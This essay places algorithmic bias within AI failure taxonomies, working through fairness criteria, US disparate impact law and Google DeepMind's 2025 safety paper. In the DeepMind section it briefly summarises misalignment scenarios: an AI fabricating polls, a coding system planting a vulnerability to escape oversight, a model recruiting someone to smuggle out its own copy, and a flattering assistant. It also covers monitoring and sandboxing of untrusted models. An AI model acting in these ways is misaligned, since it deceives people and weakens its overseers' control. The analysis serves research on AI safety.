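# Where algorithmic bias and discrimination fall in taxonomies of AI failure

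## What counts as bias, and what a failure taxonomy sorts by

Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference in how a computer system treats or represents groups of people. Researchers have reported it in software that predicts reoffending, translates text and flags offensive comments. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have drawn up taxonomies of failure, which sort the ways AI systems can do harm into categories so that developers and governments can divide up the work of preventing it. Bias has no settled place in these taxonomies. Some authors group it with systems that act against their developers' intentions, some with malfunctions, some treat it as a kind of harm in its own right, and some leave it out. They place it differently partly because they differ on what counts as bias, and partly because they use different questions to sort failures.

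### Bias, discrimination and proxies

Here, bias means only a difference in treatment, whether or not that difference is wrong. A breast-cancer screening program that invites far more women than men treats the sexes differently, and hardly anyone objects. Many writers define bias as wrongful. Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 definition, quoted in *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020), covers computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against some people in favour of others. Under that definition, anyone reporting a bias must first argue that something is unfair. The neutral definition lets people report the bias first, but they still have to argue about whether it is unfair.

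Discrimination means unjustified worse treatment or outcomes linked to a protected trait such as race, sex or age. Legal definitions vary by jurisdiction. US lawyers distinguish disparate treatment (treating people differently because of the trait) from disparate impact (a neutral rule that burdens one group more without adequate justification). The law firm Duane Morris, in *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026), explains both through criminal records. An employer who rejects black applicants with a conviction but hires white applicants with a comparable one commits disparate treatment. Rejecting everyone with a conviction is a neutral rule, but it may still be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes one race and has too little to do with the job.

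In software, the neutral rule is the more common worry because a developer can delete the race column from the data. Deleting it often achieves little. Course notes from Stanford's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* give the example of a ZIP code that correlates with both race and the outcome. A model that uses the ZIP code can still produce different predictions for different racial groups, even without a race column. The ZIP code is a proxy, a feature or target that stands in for another. Targets can also be proxies, as when a hospital wants to predict medical need but its software predicts medical cost.

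People in the United States now disagree about how far, if at all, disparate impact counts as discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal ban on employment discrimination, to cover disparate impact, and held that an employer's lack of discriminatory intent was no defence. Congress wrote the doctrine into the statute in 1991. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

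In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), argued for a much narrower doctrine, in which unequal effects matter only as evidence of probable intent. This defines discrimination by motive, whereas the *Griggs* court held that consequences could be enough. The office's main argument is that if unequal results alone can bring liability, employers will make race-based decisions to avoid them. Its example is New Haven, where white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam and the city threw out the results for fear of a lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was itself disparate treatment. The office's opinion binds no court, and private plaintiffs can still sue over disparate impact, as the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on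 Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) points out.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) also separates two kinds of harm, using a distinction from earlier work. An allocational harm arises when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans or job interviews, unfairly between social groups. A representational harm arises when a system demeans a group, shows it in a worse light or fails to recognise that it exists, as when a search engine returns a demeaning stereotype. Blodgett and colleagues read 146 papers on bias in language software and found 30 that gave allocational harm as a motive, but only four that proposed a way to measure or reduce it. The rest mostly measured stereotypes and other differences in language, sometimes on the assumption that these would eventually lead to lost jobs. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) offers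 a middle option, "capability fairness", under which a language model should perform equally well for different groups or differ justifiably, though deciding which differences are justified is still a moral question.

### One screening tool, several verdicts

Whether a tool counts as biased depends on the standard used. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a screening tool passes 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The selection rate is 60% for men and 30% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5.

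Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 2024), US agencies generally regard such a ratio as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 0.8. The tool would have to pass 48 women to reach that threshold. An employer can answer this evidence by validating the procedure, which means showing that it predicts or reflects performance in the job. The ratio is also weaker evidence when the sample is small. If the tool had passed 6 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio would again be 0.5, but chance could easily have produced it. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how these requirements might apply to AI selection tools. The commission has since moved to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, sending a rule for regulatory review in October 2026, according to the National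 Law Review, which adds that some vendors' bias audits rely on the four-fifths rule.

The ratio doesn't account for who was qualified. Researchers have other measures that do, and teaching slides from the University of Toronto reduce them to three criteria. In what follows, *A* is the protected trait, *C* is the tool's decision and *Y* is whether the applicant was actually qualified.

- Independence: *C* is independent of *A*. The tool passes men and women at the same rate.
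- Separation: *C* is independent of *A*, given *Y*. Qualified women pass as often as qualified men, and unqualified women as often as unqualified men.
- Sufficiency: *Y* is independent of *A*, given *C*. A pass is equally good evidence of being qualified for both sexes, and so is a rejection.

The tool fails independence regardless, but whether it meets the other criteria depends on the base rates, meaning how many men and women are actually qualified. The table uses three invented pairs of base rates. In every column the tool passes the same 60 men and 30 women.

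| | 56 men, 38 women qualified | 80 men, 20 women qualified | 60 men, 30 women qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified share of those it passes | men 80%, women 80% | men 93%, women 47% | men 100%, women 100% |
| Qualified share of those it rejects | men 20%, women 20% | men 60%, women 9% | men 0%, women 0% |
| Share of qualified people it rejects | men 14%, women 37% | men 30%, women 30% | men 0%, women 0% |
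| Share of unqualified people it passes | men 27%, women 10% | men 20%, women 20% | men 0%, women 0% |
| Criteria it meets | sufficiency | separation | sufficiency and separation |

In the case with 56 qualified men and 38 qualified women, the employer can truthfully say that a pass means the same for everyone, because four in five of the men who pass are qualified, and so are four in five of the women. A qualified woman can truthfully answer that the tool is more than twice as likely to reject her as it is to reject a qualified man.

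A better tool would not in general end the argument, short of a perfect one. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a proof for tools that give scores between 0 and 1, and the core of it is short. Call a score calibrated if, among people with a score of 0.7, 70% turn out positive in every group. The average score in a group then equals its base rate, *b*. Now require also that positive people have the same average score, *x*, in every group, and negative people the same average score, *y*. Then

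*bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* = *b*, and so *y* = (1 − *x*) · *b* / (1 − *b*).

If two groups have different base rates *b*, the same *x* and *y* can satisfy the equation for both only when prediction is perfect (*x* = 1 and *y* = 0).

This conflict became public when critics and defenders of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, judged it by different criteria. According to *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), the program's scores matched the actual probability of reoffending regardless of skin colour, but it wrongly marked black people as high-risk much more often than white people.

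The employer also can't escape the problem by lowering the pass mark for women until 48 pass. That would fix the ratio by treating applicants differently because of their sex, which is what the Office of Legal Counsel fears employers will do.

So anyone who calls the tool's output biased must already have chosen a standard. This holds even for the neutral definition, since somebody has to decide which difference to measure and what "qualified" means. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, complained that the rush to define fairness had left the field with "wildly inconsistent terminology". More consistent terms would help, but they wouldn't settle why a gap between groups should concern anyone, the question that opens the textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness*. Blodgett and colleagues call the analysis of bias "inherently normative",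 and the table supports their view.

### Five questions about a refused loan

Even when everyone agrees that a decision was discriminatory, its place in a taxonomy is still open. Suppose a bank buys a credit model that a software firm trained on old repayment records. The model gives low scores to applicants from a postcode where most residents are black. A loan officer follows the score and refuses a black applicant who would have repaid, though nobody at the bank or the firm wanted this.

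An author who sorts failures by cause can label this one "AI system" because the model produced the score. "Human" is also defensible, because the officer could have overruled the score and the firm could have chosen other data. The choice depends on how far back along the causal chain the author looks.

A taxonomy that sorts failures by intent would class the model's pattern of rejecting applicants from one neighbourhood as accidental, because nobody intended it. The label would change to deliberate if a manager noticed the pattern and kept the model because it excluded that neighbourhood, even though the applicant would get the same letter.

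An author who sorts by the kind of harm doesn't need this history. The refusal is an allocational harm, or simply "discrimination", whether the manager was careless or malicious. The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks drawn from many published lists, classifies each entry separately by cause and by harm.

The failure could be said to have arisen during training, before the bank had bought anything, or on the day of the refusal, or possibly earlier than either. Blodgett and colleagues found that nearly all of the 146 papers they reviewed looked for bias in a system's predictions, and many also in its data, but few examined the decisions people make before that. One exception, by Sap and colleagues, studied workers who label tweets as offensive to train filters. Workers who were first given information about dialect were significantly less likely to apply that label to tweets with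 features of African-American English, so part of the bias came from the instructions.

Severity differs from other sorting criteria because authors often use it to decide which failures to include at all. One refused loan is minor compared with a failed power grid. Thousands of refusals across a country are significant, but they may still fall below a threshold an author set with catastrophes in mind.

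The same letter from the bank is therefore AI-caused, accidental, allocational, minor and a fault of training. These labels are compatible, so two taxonomies can put bias in different places and still agree on the facts.

### How structure joined accidents and misuse

The best-known way of sorting AI risks uses both cause and intent to divide them into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this division standard in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They described misuse as people using AI unethically, most clearly when they act with malice, and accidents as harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

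They objected that both labels direct attention to the last link in a causal chain. The remedy for misuse is to change a bad actor's motives or access, and the remedy for accidents is a more careful engineer. In both cases, one agent behaving differently could greatly reduce the chance of harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed a third view, the structural perspective, for situations where changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the risk about the same. Their example was Europe's railways before 1914. On one reading of the war's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them.

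The three views were meant to be compatible. For example, the fatal Uber self-driving car crash in early 2018 was an accident that also had structural causes. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off that brake because they worried that jerky stops would make the car look worse than its competitors. At the time, Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

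Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention bias only once in the essay, in passing, naming "accidental algorithmic bias" as a risk that single companies or countries can properly handle alone. A few lines earlier, they list segregation among the bad outcomes that can come about without anyone wanting them, as a reason to bring social scientists into the field. These two remarks are hard to reconcile, because the one-agent test gives different answers for one applicant's loan and for her neighbourhood. If the bank in the example replaces its model, the applicant gets her loan, so by that test the refusal was an accident. But if every other lender relies on the same repayment records, her neighbours remain short of credit whatever this bank does, and that looks structural.

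Carelessness is also hard to classify. Suppose the bank never checked its model for racial differences, though it easily could have. Under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's wording, that might count as unethical use, and therefore as misuse. It would not count under a follow-up post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, which describes misuse as use for a malicious purpose. In the discussion below the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replies that people do attach blame to the word "accident" when a product is already on sale, as they did with Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was at fault. If he is right, a bank has reason to prefer that its failures be called structural.

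Shah is also the first author of Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The paper deals with harms large enough to significantly harm humanity, and it divides their causes into four. In plain terms:

- Misuse is harm that a user intends and the developer does not.
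- Misalignment is harm that the system "knowingly" causes against the developer's intent, on a very broad definition of knowing.
- A mistake is harm from a short sequence of outputs whose consequences the system did not know.
- Structural risk is harm from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems, which changing any one of them would not have prevented.

Accidents were a separate category in 2019 but no longer are. If no user intended the harm and no wider structure explains it, the harm is now classified by what the system knew.

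## Google DeepMind's 2025 paper: a biased loan model listed under misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, divides AI harm into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Its misalignment section describes five scenarios. The first, "Statistical biases", concerns decision software that disproportionately rejects loan applications from minority groups. The second is an assistant that agrees with whatever opinion the user has expressed, and the third is a trading system that has come to believe its own fraud is legitimate. In the fourth, an AI city planner fabricates polls to get its plan adopted. In the fifth, a programming system plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code later without oversight.

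The credit model is unlike the last two examples because it has no plan and hides nothing. Few people would say that it "knowingly" harmed anyone, as the paper's definition of misalignment puts it. The paper gives the scenario only one sentence of description and a brief note on possible causes. Still, classifying it as misalignment follows from the paper's definitions, which also determine where other kinds of discrimination belong.

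Shah and colleagues group harms that similar measures would prevent into four areas. The right measures depend heavily on who intends harm, so the areas do too. Their overview diagram attributes misuse to a hostile user, misalignment to a hostile AI, mistakes to the complexity of the real world, and structural risks to incentives and culture. They say this is "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system that recruited a criminal to smuggle out a copy of itself would fall under both misuse and misalignment. The blogger thezvi, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, asked how complete the list is. It has at least two gaps in its coverage of discrimination.

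### What a credit model "knows"

Shah and colleagues' short definition of misalignment is harm that a system knowingly causes against the developer's intent. Their longer definition replaces "knowingly" with a condition that an engineer could in principle check. Under it, a system's behaviour is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or in the process that trained it.

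This version does not require awareness. Suppose the bank's model is a language model that reads applications and never mentions race when asked to explain a score. A researcher could record its activations, the numbers its layers produce as it reads, for several thousand applicants whose race she knows. She could then train a probe, a small separate classifier, to guess race from those numbers. If the probe guessed well for new applicants, the model would count as "knowing" their race, whether or not it could put that into words.

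Shah and colleagues admit that this notion of knowledge is very broad, and say they chose the short definition for simplicity. A footnote gives examples, including a model with a learned "instinctive" bias and one that training has led to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. They also compare what a system knows with a person's unconscious biases, which affect what the person does even if he can't describe them. A loan officer who sincerely thinks he looks only at income, but who marks black applicants down, would "know" about race in this sense.

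The loan scenario fits the paper's definition of misalignment, which requires only that a model cause harm for intrinsic reasons its designers wouldn't endorse. The paper suggests "flawed cognition" as a possible cause, meaning that some part of the model changes the evaluation because of the applicant's protected status. That part is inside the model, so the reason is intrinsic. The designers presumably wouldn't endorse it, and the rejected applicants are harmed.

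An intrinsic reason can also be an incorrect input to training, such as bad data or a badly chosen reward. Shah and colleagues concede that this may be hard to separate from flawed cognition. The two are certainly hard to separate in cases of bias, since a model can learn to mark people down from records of people doing the same.

A mistake, by contrast, has an extrinsic reason, which lies in circumstances the system was never told about rather than in the model or its training. In the paper's example, the system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral but hasn't said so.

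The paper's other everyday example of a mistake is an AI system that read a sarcastic suggestion to put glue on pizza, so that the cheese would stick, and passed it on as serious advice. The system had the text, and a better one would have caught the sarcasm. So the glue advice counts as a mistake only if "could in principle predict" means what this particular model could predict with the abilities it has. By the same reading, a loan model too crude to pick up on race, directly or through other details, can't "know" race. But the definition also counts factors present in the training process, and a training set may contain plenty that the model failed to learn, so whether such a model "knows" race isn't quite settled.

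### Five versions of the loan model

Small changes to the loan model put it in different areas. Only the first half of the first row below comes from the paper. The other placements apply the paper's definitions to new cases.

| Version of the loan model | Area | What the placement depends on |
|---|---|---|
| It uses race, or a proxy for race | Misalignment | Whether the designers would reject that reason |
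| It learned from biased past decisions | Misalignment | Whether the training data contradict what the designers wanted |
| It lacked a fact about the applicant | Mistake, at least for a single refusal | Whether the reason was outside the system |
| The lender wanted minority applicants refused | Misuse if the developer objects, no area if the developer agrees | The developer's intent |
| It predicts repayment accurately in an unequal society | Structural risk for the group, no clear area for a single refusal | Whether one bank could have prevented the harm |

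The paper's example is a model that uses race directly, which is probably rarer in practice than one that uses a proxy. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) notes that lending algorithms exclude race and gender to comply with fair lending laws. The typical problem is a proxy such as the postcode. A proxy is an intrinsic reason because it is one of the model's inputs. Whether it makes the model misaligned depends on the designers, who may have deliberately included the postcode because it helps predict default. For the model to count as misaligned, they would have to accept the postcode as a predictor of default but reject it as a stand-in for race, even though a single number in the model can serve as both.

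A model that learned from biased past decisions is easier to place. Suppose the software firm had trained its model to predict which applicants loan officers approved, instead of which borrowers repaid. If the officers had been harsher on black applicants, a model that imitated them perfectly would be too. Amazon had the same problem with a hiring tool it built between 2014 and 2017, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The tool rated résumés for technical jobs from one to five and was trained on ten years of the company's own hiring. Removing gendered terms didn't eliminate the gender bias, because the model relied on other proxies for gender.

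Shah and colleagues call this source of misalignment specification gaming, which covers training data or rewards that push a system away from what its designers wanted. In *Input Fallacy*, a law review article on credit algorithms, Gillis (2022) lists two other causes of unfairness that would also fit this category, unrepresentative data and a badly measured outcome. The DeepMind paper's second source of misalignment, goal misgeneralisation, could also produce a biased loan model. A system may learn a rule that works on its training data but fails in a new setting. For example, living near a certain railway line might predict default in the city where the training data was collected, but predict only race in the next city the bank enters.

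Now suppose the model was fair in both respects but had no record that the applicant had paid her rent on time for ten years, because no landlord ever reported it. The paper's discussion of mistakes includes a similar case, in which clinicians pass on key information by word of mouth and an AI system that sees only the digital records makes a poor decision. The loan refusal is also a mistake, because the reason for the bad output is outside the system.

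Missing information of this kind isn't spread evenly among borrowers. Stanford's Graduate School of Business describes a study that used anonymised credit data on 50 million people. To estimate whether people rejected for mortgages would have defaulted, the researchers, Blattner and Nelson, looked at how those people had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. They found that credit scores were less accurate for low-income and minority borrowers. The scores were still less accurate when the researchers built models specially tuned to those borrowers, according to Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit*. This counts against the explanation some experts had given, that the ban on using race stops lenders from adjusting for real differences between groups.

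The same missing rent record can support three placements, depending on how much of the case one considers. The model can't see the unreported rent, which suggests a mistake. But it can see that the applicant's file is thin, and if it has learned to mark thin files down and the designers wouldn't endorse that, the reason is intrinsic and the model is misaligned. The paper also limits mistakes to a sequence of outputs short enough that society can be treated as roughly constant. Ten years of refusals across a country don't meet that condition, so they look more like a structural risk. Yet a structural risk is one that no single change would have prevented, and Blattner suggests a change lenders could make, which is to approve some loans as an experiment.

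If a lender wants its loan model to discriminate, the classification depends on whether the developer wanted that too. A bank that buys an ordinary credit model and deploys it because it shuts out a black neighbourhood is misusing it, provided the software firm didn't intend that. The paper's definition of use includes deploying and modifying a system as well as giving it instructions. But if the bank built the model itself, or the firm built it to the bank's wishes, the developer is discriminating deliberately, and the harm fits none of the paper's four areas. Misuse and misalignment both require harm that goes against the developer's intent, mistakes lead to consequences the developer didn't intend, and Shah and colleagues reserve the structural area for harms nobody intends.

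The last version of the model predicts repayment accurately from income and existing debts. One group earns less than another, partly because of past discrimination, so the model refuses more of its members. Gillis distinguishes inputs that reflect a biased world from inputs that were measured badly, and income here is the first kind. The model isn't misaligned, because its designers endorse income as a reason, and it hasn't made a mistake, because its predictions are accurate. If a refused applicant really would have defaulted, it is even debatable whether she has suffered a harm.

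*The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*, a 2018 paper on software that predicts reoffending, provides an argument for a structural reading. A statistic may correctly describe how often people in a group reoffend, but a court that applies it to one defendant treats it as a fact about that person's disposition. The group then gets harsher penalties and fewer opportunities, which pushes the statistic up. Credit could work the same way, since people who can't get a mortgage lose a common way of building wealth and so look riskier the next time they apply. No single bank can stop that cycle, but one bank could have approved this applicant, so her refusal on its own doesn't count as structural, and it doesn't clearly fit any other area.

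None of this refutes the paper, which does not claim full coverage. But in both gaps, the developer is content with what the model does.

### Finding race in the model and finding it in the decision

A probe can show that a model contains information about race without showing that race affected any score. In an invented example, credit model A scores people on income and debts. Model B does the same but also deducts 20 points if the applicant is black. Model C deducts 20 points from anyone in a particular postcode. If all three are language models that read full applications, a probe might recover race about equally well from each, because names, addresses and schools are clues to it.

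A better test is to change one detail and score the application again. Changing only the applicant's race affects the score in model B but not in A or C. Changing only the postcode affects it in C. Model C still disadvantages black applicants more. If 60% of black applicants and 10% of white applicants live in the penalised postcode, the average deduction is 12 points for black applicants and 2 points for white applicants.

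Shah and colleagues know about this weakness. In their chapter on interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, they write that purely correlational methods such as probing don't give much confidence, and that causal tests can give much more. They could also reasonably reply that their definition is about the reasons for an output, and a factor that a model represents but never uses isn't a reason for anything. So a causal test must first show that race changed the score, and the probe is needed only to show that this reason was inside the system. Their description of the loan scenario is also causal, since they say that part of the model *changes* the evaluation.

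This reply deals with A and B but doesn't help much with C, where the causal test finds that the model uses the postcode and not race. Model C is misaligned only if its designers would refuse to endorse its use of the postcode, and examining the model can't reveal whether they would. The reply is also hard to apply to simple scorecards, which add up points for ten or so inputs and have hardly any internals to probe. One could train a classifier to guess race from the inputs, but its accuracy would be the same for every scorecard with those inputs, including the fair ones.

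### When the developer accepts the gap

The classification therefore depends largely on what the developer wants, and developers often have mixed feelings. Suppose the software firm audits model C in March and finds the 10-point gap. Removing the postcode would make the model a little worse at predicting default, so the firm keeps the postcode. The firm has decided to accept the gap, though it didn't set out to harm black applicants and would be happy if the gap disappeared.

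The definitions don't settle whether the loan model is misaligned. It fits the short version, harm against the developer's intent, because the firm never intended the gap. It may not fit the longer version, which covers harm for reasons the designers wouldn't endorse, because the firm arguably endorsed using the postcode by keeping it after the audit. On that reading, the model was misaligned until March and stopped being misaligned when the firm read the audit, even though nothing changed for the applicants.

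The best defence is that Shah and colleagues are dividing up technical work. Getting a model to do what its developer wants is an engineering problem, while law and politics have to influence what the developer wants. They describe their misalignment as a specific subset of what other writers have included under alignment, and they call governance at least as important as the technical side. They also argue that better alignment methods would help regulators, because a developer who can train a model towards any target can also train it towards a vaguely worded legal one. If a law required lenders to remove gaps like the one in model C, a developer who complied would intend to remove them, and a model that still had one would again be misaligned.

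That defence is sound as far as the engineering goes, but it also means that a model can be "not misaligned" and still discriminatory. Under the DeepMind definitions, the bias counts as misalignment because the developer did not intend it. If the developer did intend it, the model would not be misaligned. In *Griggs*, lack of intent was no defence against a claim of discrimination.

### One model at two banks

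Shah and colleagues claim that misalignment, unlike the other three areas, is a property of the AI system itself. They write that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for specific inputs, whereas the other areas require looking at the wider setting.

Discrimination often depends on that setting. Suppose 80% of white applicants and 70% of black applicants score above 600 on a credit model, while 50% of white applicants and 20% of black applicants score above 700. One bank lends to everyone above 600, so its approval rate for black applicants is 0.875 times its rate for white applicants. Another bank uses the same model on the same mix of applicants but lends only above 700, so its ratio is 0.4. Under the four-fifths rule for hiring, the first bank would pass and the second would fail badly. A third bank might use low scores to decide whom to offer free debt advice, so a low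 score could be a benefit. An engineer who examined only the model could not tell which of these banks was using it.

The phrase "for specific inputs" is a partial answer. The model and an applicant's application are enough to determine whether race changed her score, which is close to the question a US lawyer asks about disparate treatment. Disparate impact also depends on the cut-off, the pool of applicants and the lender's alternatives. The paper's claim is therefore plausible for disparate treatment but wrong for disparate impact.

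The definition of misalignment includes harm and the designers' endorsement, neither of which is inside the model. So even for the first kind, examining the model is enough only if somebody has already settled which reasons are unacceptable. The law has largely settled this for race in lending, but people still disagree about postcodes, as with model C.

### Remedies designed for other dangers

The paper covers only severe harm. Shah and colleagues leave the threshold to society, but they say that no harm that happens regularly is severe in their sense. A self-driving car crash doesn't qualify, because human drivers regularly have fatal crashes. By that standard a biased loan decision doesn't qualify either, especially since their own scenario describes such bias as something people have often found. The rule about regular harms would also make it hard to argue that millions of refusals across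 a country add up to severe harm.

This limits the paper's strategy more than its definitions. Shah and colleagues say that the four areas apply to harms from AI in general, so they can consistently call a biased loan model misaligned while designing their defences for severe harms. For most ordinary risks they favour "observe and mitigate", which means releasing a system in stages, watching for problems and fixing them. They think severe harms need precautions in advance because waiting for them to occur would be too dangerous.

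Shah and colleagues propose two layers of precautions against misalignment. The first tries to train a better model, mainly through amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge outputs that are too hard to judge alone. For example, two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers for a human judge. This could help a rejected loan applicant if one copy pointed out that the other had relied on a postcode, but only if the judge regarded that as a flaw. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggest that developers could try to model such errors and correct for them. Human bias is the main difficulty in dealing with discrimination, because the people whose judgments train the model may themselves be biased.

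The second layer is designed for cases where training has failed. It treats the model as an untrusted insider, with restricted access, isolated computing environments and constant monitoring. Most of this is useless against a biased credit score, because the harm is in the scores the bank wants the model to produce. Monitoring for suspicious individual outputs doesn't help much either, because a single loan refusal rarely looks suspicious. The pattern shows up only when someone compares thousands of outputs by race.

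The paper groups harms by remedy, and one of its main remedies for mistakes, making systems more capable, would not fix the biased loan model. A more capable model would have recognised the sarcasm about the glue, but one trained on prejudiced loan officers' decisions would copy their prejudice more exactly. It might also be better at working out race from the details left in the file. Shah and colleagues also recommend ordinary safety engineering for mistakes, such as testing and staged release, and both would be familiar to a fair-lending team. But the fault is in what the training rewarded, which is a good reason to file this kind of bias under misalignment, even if most of the misalignment toolkit was built with deceptive AI in mind.

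Inequality appears once more in the paper, in its list of structural risks, where Shah and colleagues mention "growing inequalities" and misinformation as things that could make a democracy harder to run. The passage is about political stability and doesn't discuss people being treated worse because of race or sex. The paper also leaves structural risks out of scope.

### Other DeepMind documents

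*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a blog post that introduced the paper in April 2025, suggests that the loan scenario doesn't reflect DeepMind's general view of bias very closely. The post defines misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Its example is a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to get seats other people have already taken. A model that imitates prejudiced loan officers might just about fit this definition, if predicting their decisions counts as a goal, but a scorecard with a bad postcode rule hardly does. The post mentions bias as one of the issues that DeepMind's wider responsibility work addresses, and it describes AGI safety as complementing that work. It also calls the third area "accidents", where the paper has "mistakes". Dragan, Shah and their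 two co-authors all worked on the paper too, so they evidently didn't regard the wording as fixed.

DeepMind's later safety documents are narrower in scope and don't replace the four areas. The company updated its Frontier Safety Framework in 2025, and according to *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), it monitors for "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. A credit model can discriminate without any unusual abilities, so these thresholds are a poor way to catch a biased one. In June 2026 DeepMind published a taxonomy of threats from rogue AI agents. Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) lists its three categories as loss of control, sabotage of work, and direct harm such as stealing a model or destroying critical assets.

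## The International AI Safety Report: a malfunction in 2025, out of scope in 2026

The International AI Safety Report sorts AI risks for governments. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many different tasks, and it recommends no policies. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, commissioned it as a shared summary of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and about 30 countries nominate experts to advise the writers.

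The interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024), put bias under "risks from malfunctions". The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), did the same and gave bias eight pages, twice as many as reliability and nearly as many as loss of control. A short First Key Update in October 2025 covered new capabilities and their implications for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (February 2026), has no section on bias.

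### Eight pages on bias

The International AI Safety Report changed its definition of bias between its first two editions. In 2024 it was "unjustified favouritism" towards or against someone because of their characteristics. In 2025 it became "systematic errors in algorithmic systems that favour certain groups or worldviews", often with unfair outcomes. Adding "worldviews" extends the definition to political slant. A system that makes systematic errors has presumably malfunctioned, so the new definition comes close to making bias a malfunction. But it also names existing social inequalities as a source of bias, and a model that accurately reflects an inequality hasn't obviously made an error.

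Much of the evidence in Bengio's 2025 edition concerns stereotypes. Researchers found that image generators exaggerated how many pilots are men and how many hairdressers are women. The generators also showed too many white people in all but a few occupations, such as pastor and rapper. When a prompt gave no age, they mostly showed adults between 18 and 40. Language models responded differently to African American Vernacular English than to Standard American English. One system's answers were more conservative in languages associated with conservative societies and more liberal in languages associated with progressive ones.

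There is less research on some traits than on others. At a leading fairness conference in 2023, studies were twice as likely to address race and gender as age. Researchers also disagree about compounding bias, where someone with two disadvantaged traits fares worse than either trait alone would suggest. Models that screen CVs or write news often favoured white women's names over black women's, but in some studies black or Hispanic men did worst. The International AI Safety Report calls this evidence "nascent and inconclusive".

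The 2025 report lists nine sources of bias, covering every stage from collecting data to learning from users' feedback. Most of them involve data. Training sets are overwhelmingly English and Western, and they draw on digitised text, which leaves out oral traditions. A model built to support expectant mothers in rural Malawi will not work as expected if its developers trained it on data from mothers in urban Canada. The report also counts leaving out sensitive attributes such as age or sex, a common remedy for bias, as a possible source of it in healthcare models, because the predictions may then suit some patients less well.

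Developers can try to remove bias before training, by adding examples of underrepresented groups or masking race and gender in the data; during training, by changing how the model learns; or afterwards, by adjusting its outputs. Many companies combine these methods because each has limits. One common training method, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers, can add biases of its own, depending on who does the rating. The 2025 International AI Safety Report describes "substantial improvements" overall but still calls the methods unreliable.

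The 2025 International AI Safety Report also acknowledges that making a system fairer can reduce its accuracy, privacy or efficiency. Its example of a remedy that went wrong is Google's Gemini, which drew women of colour as US senators from the 1800s. It suggests that Gemini's developers may have tried to ensure racial diversity without foreseeing requests for historical pictures. The report cites the proof that a tool generally can't meet every fairness criterion at once, but also studies in which reducing bias lowered accuracy only a little. These findings are compatible because a tool that can't meet several criteria exactly may still come close when the groups' base rates are similar.

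More fundamentally, the International AI Safety Report admits that nobody knows how to measure bias in general. Some data reflect real differences between groups, such as how common a disease is, and some perpetuate prejudice. The report says it remains unclear how to tell them apart or what success would look like.

### What counts as a malfunction

The report divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which come from widespread deployment. It groups bias with unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions because all three can cause harm that no user intended, though they have little else in common. A chatbot that invents a court case is unreliable, while loss of control refers to hypothetical systems that escape human control. Google DeepMind's category of "mistakes" is narrower and would exclude most learned bias, because that bias comes from training.

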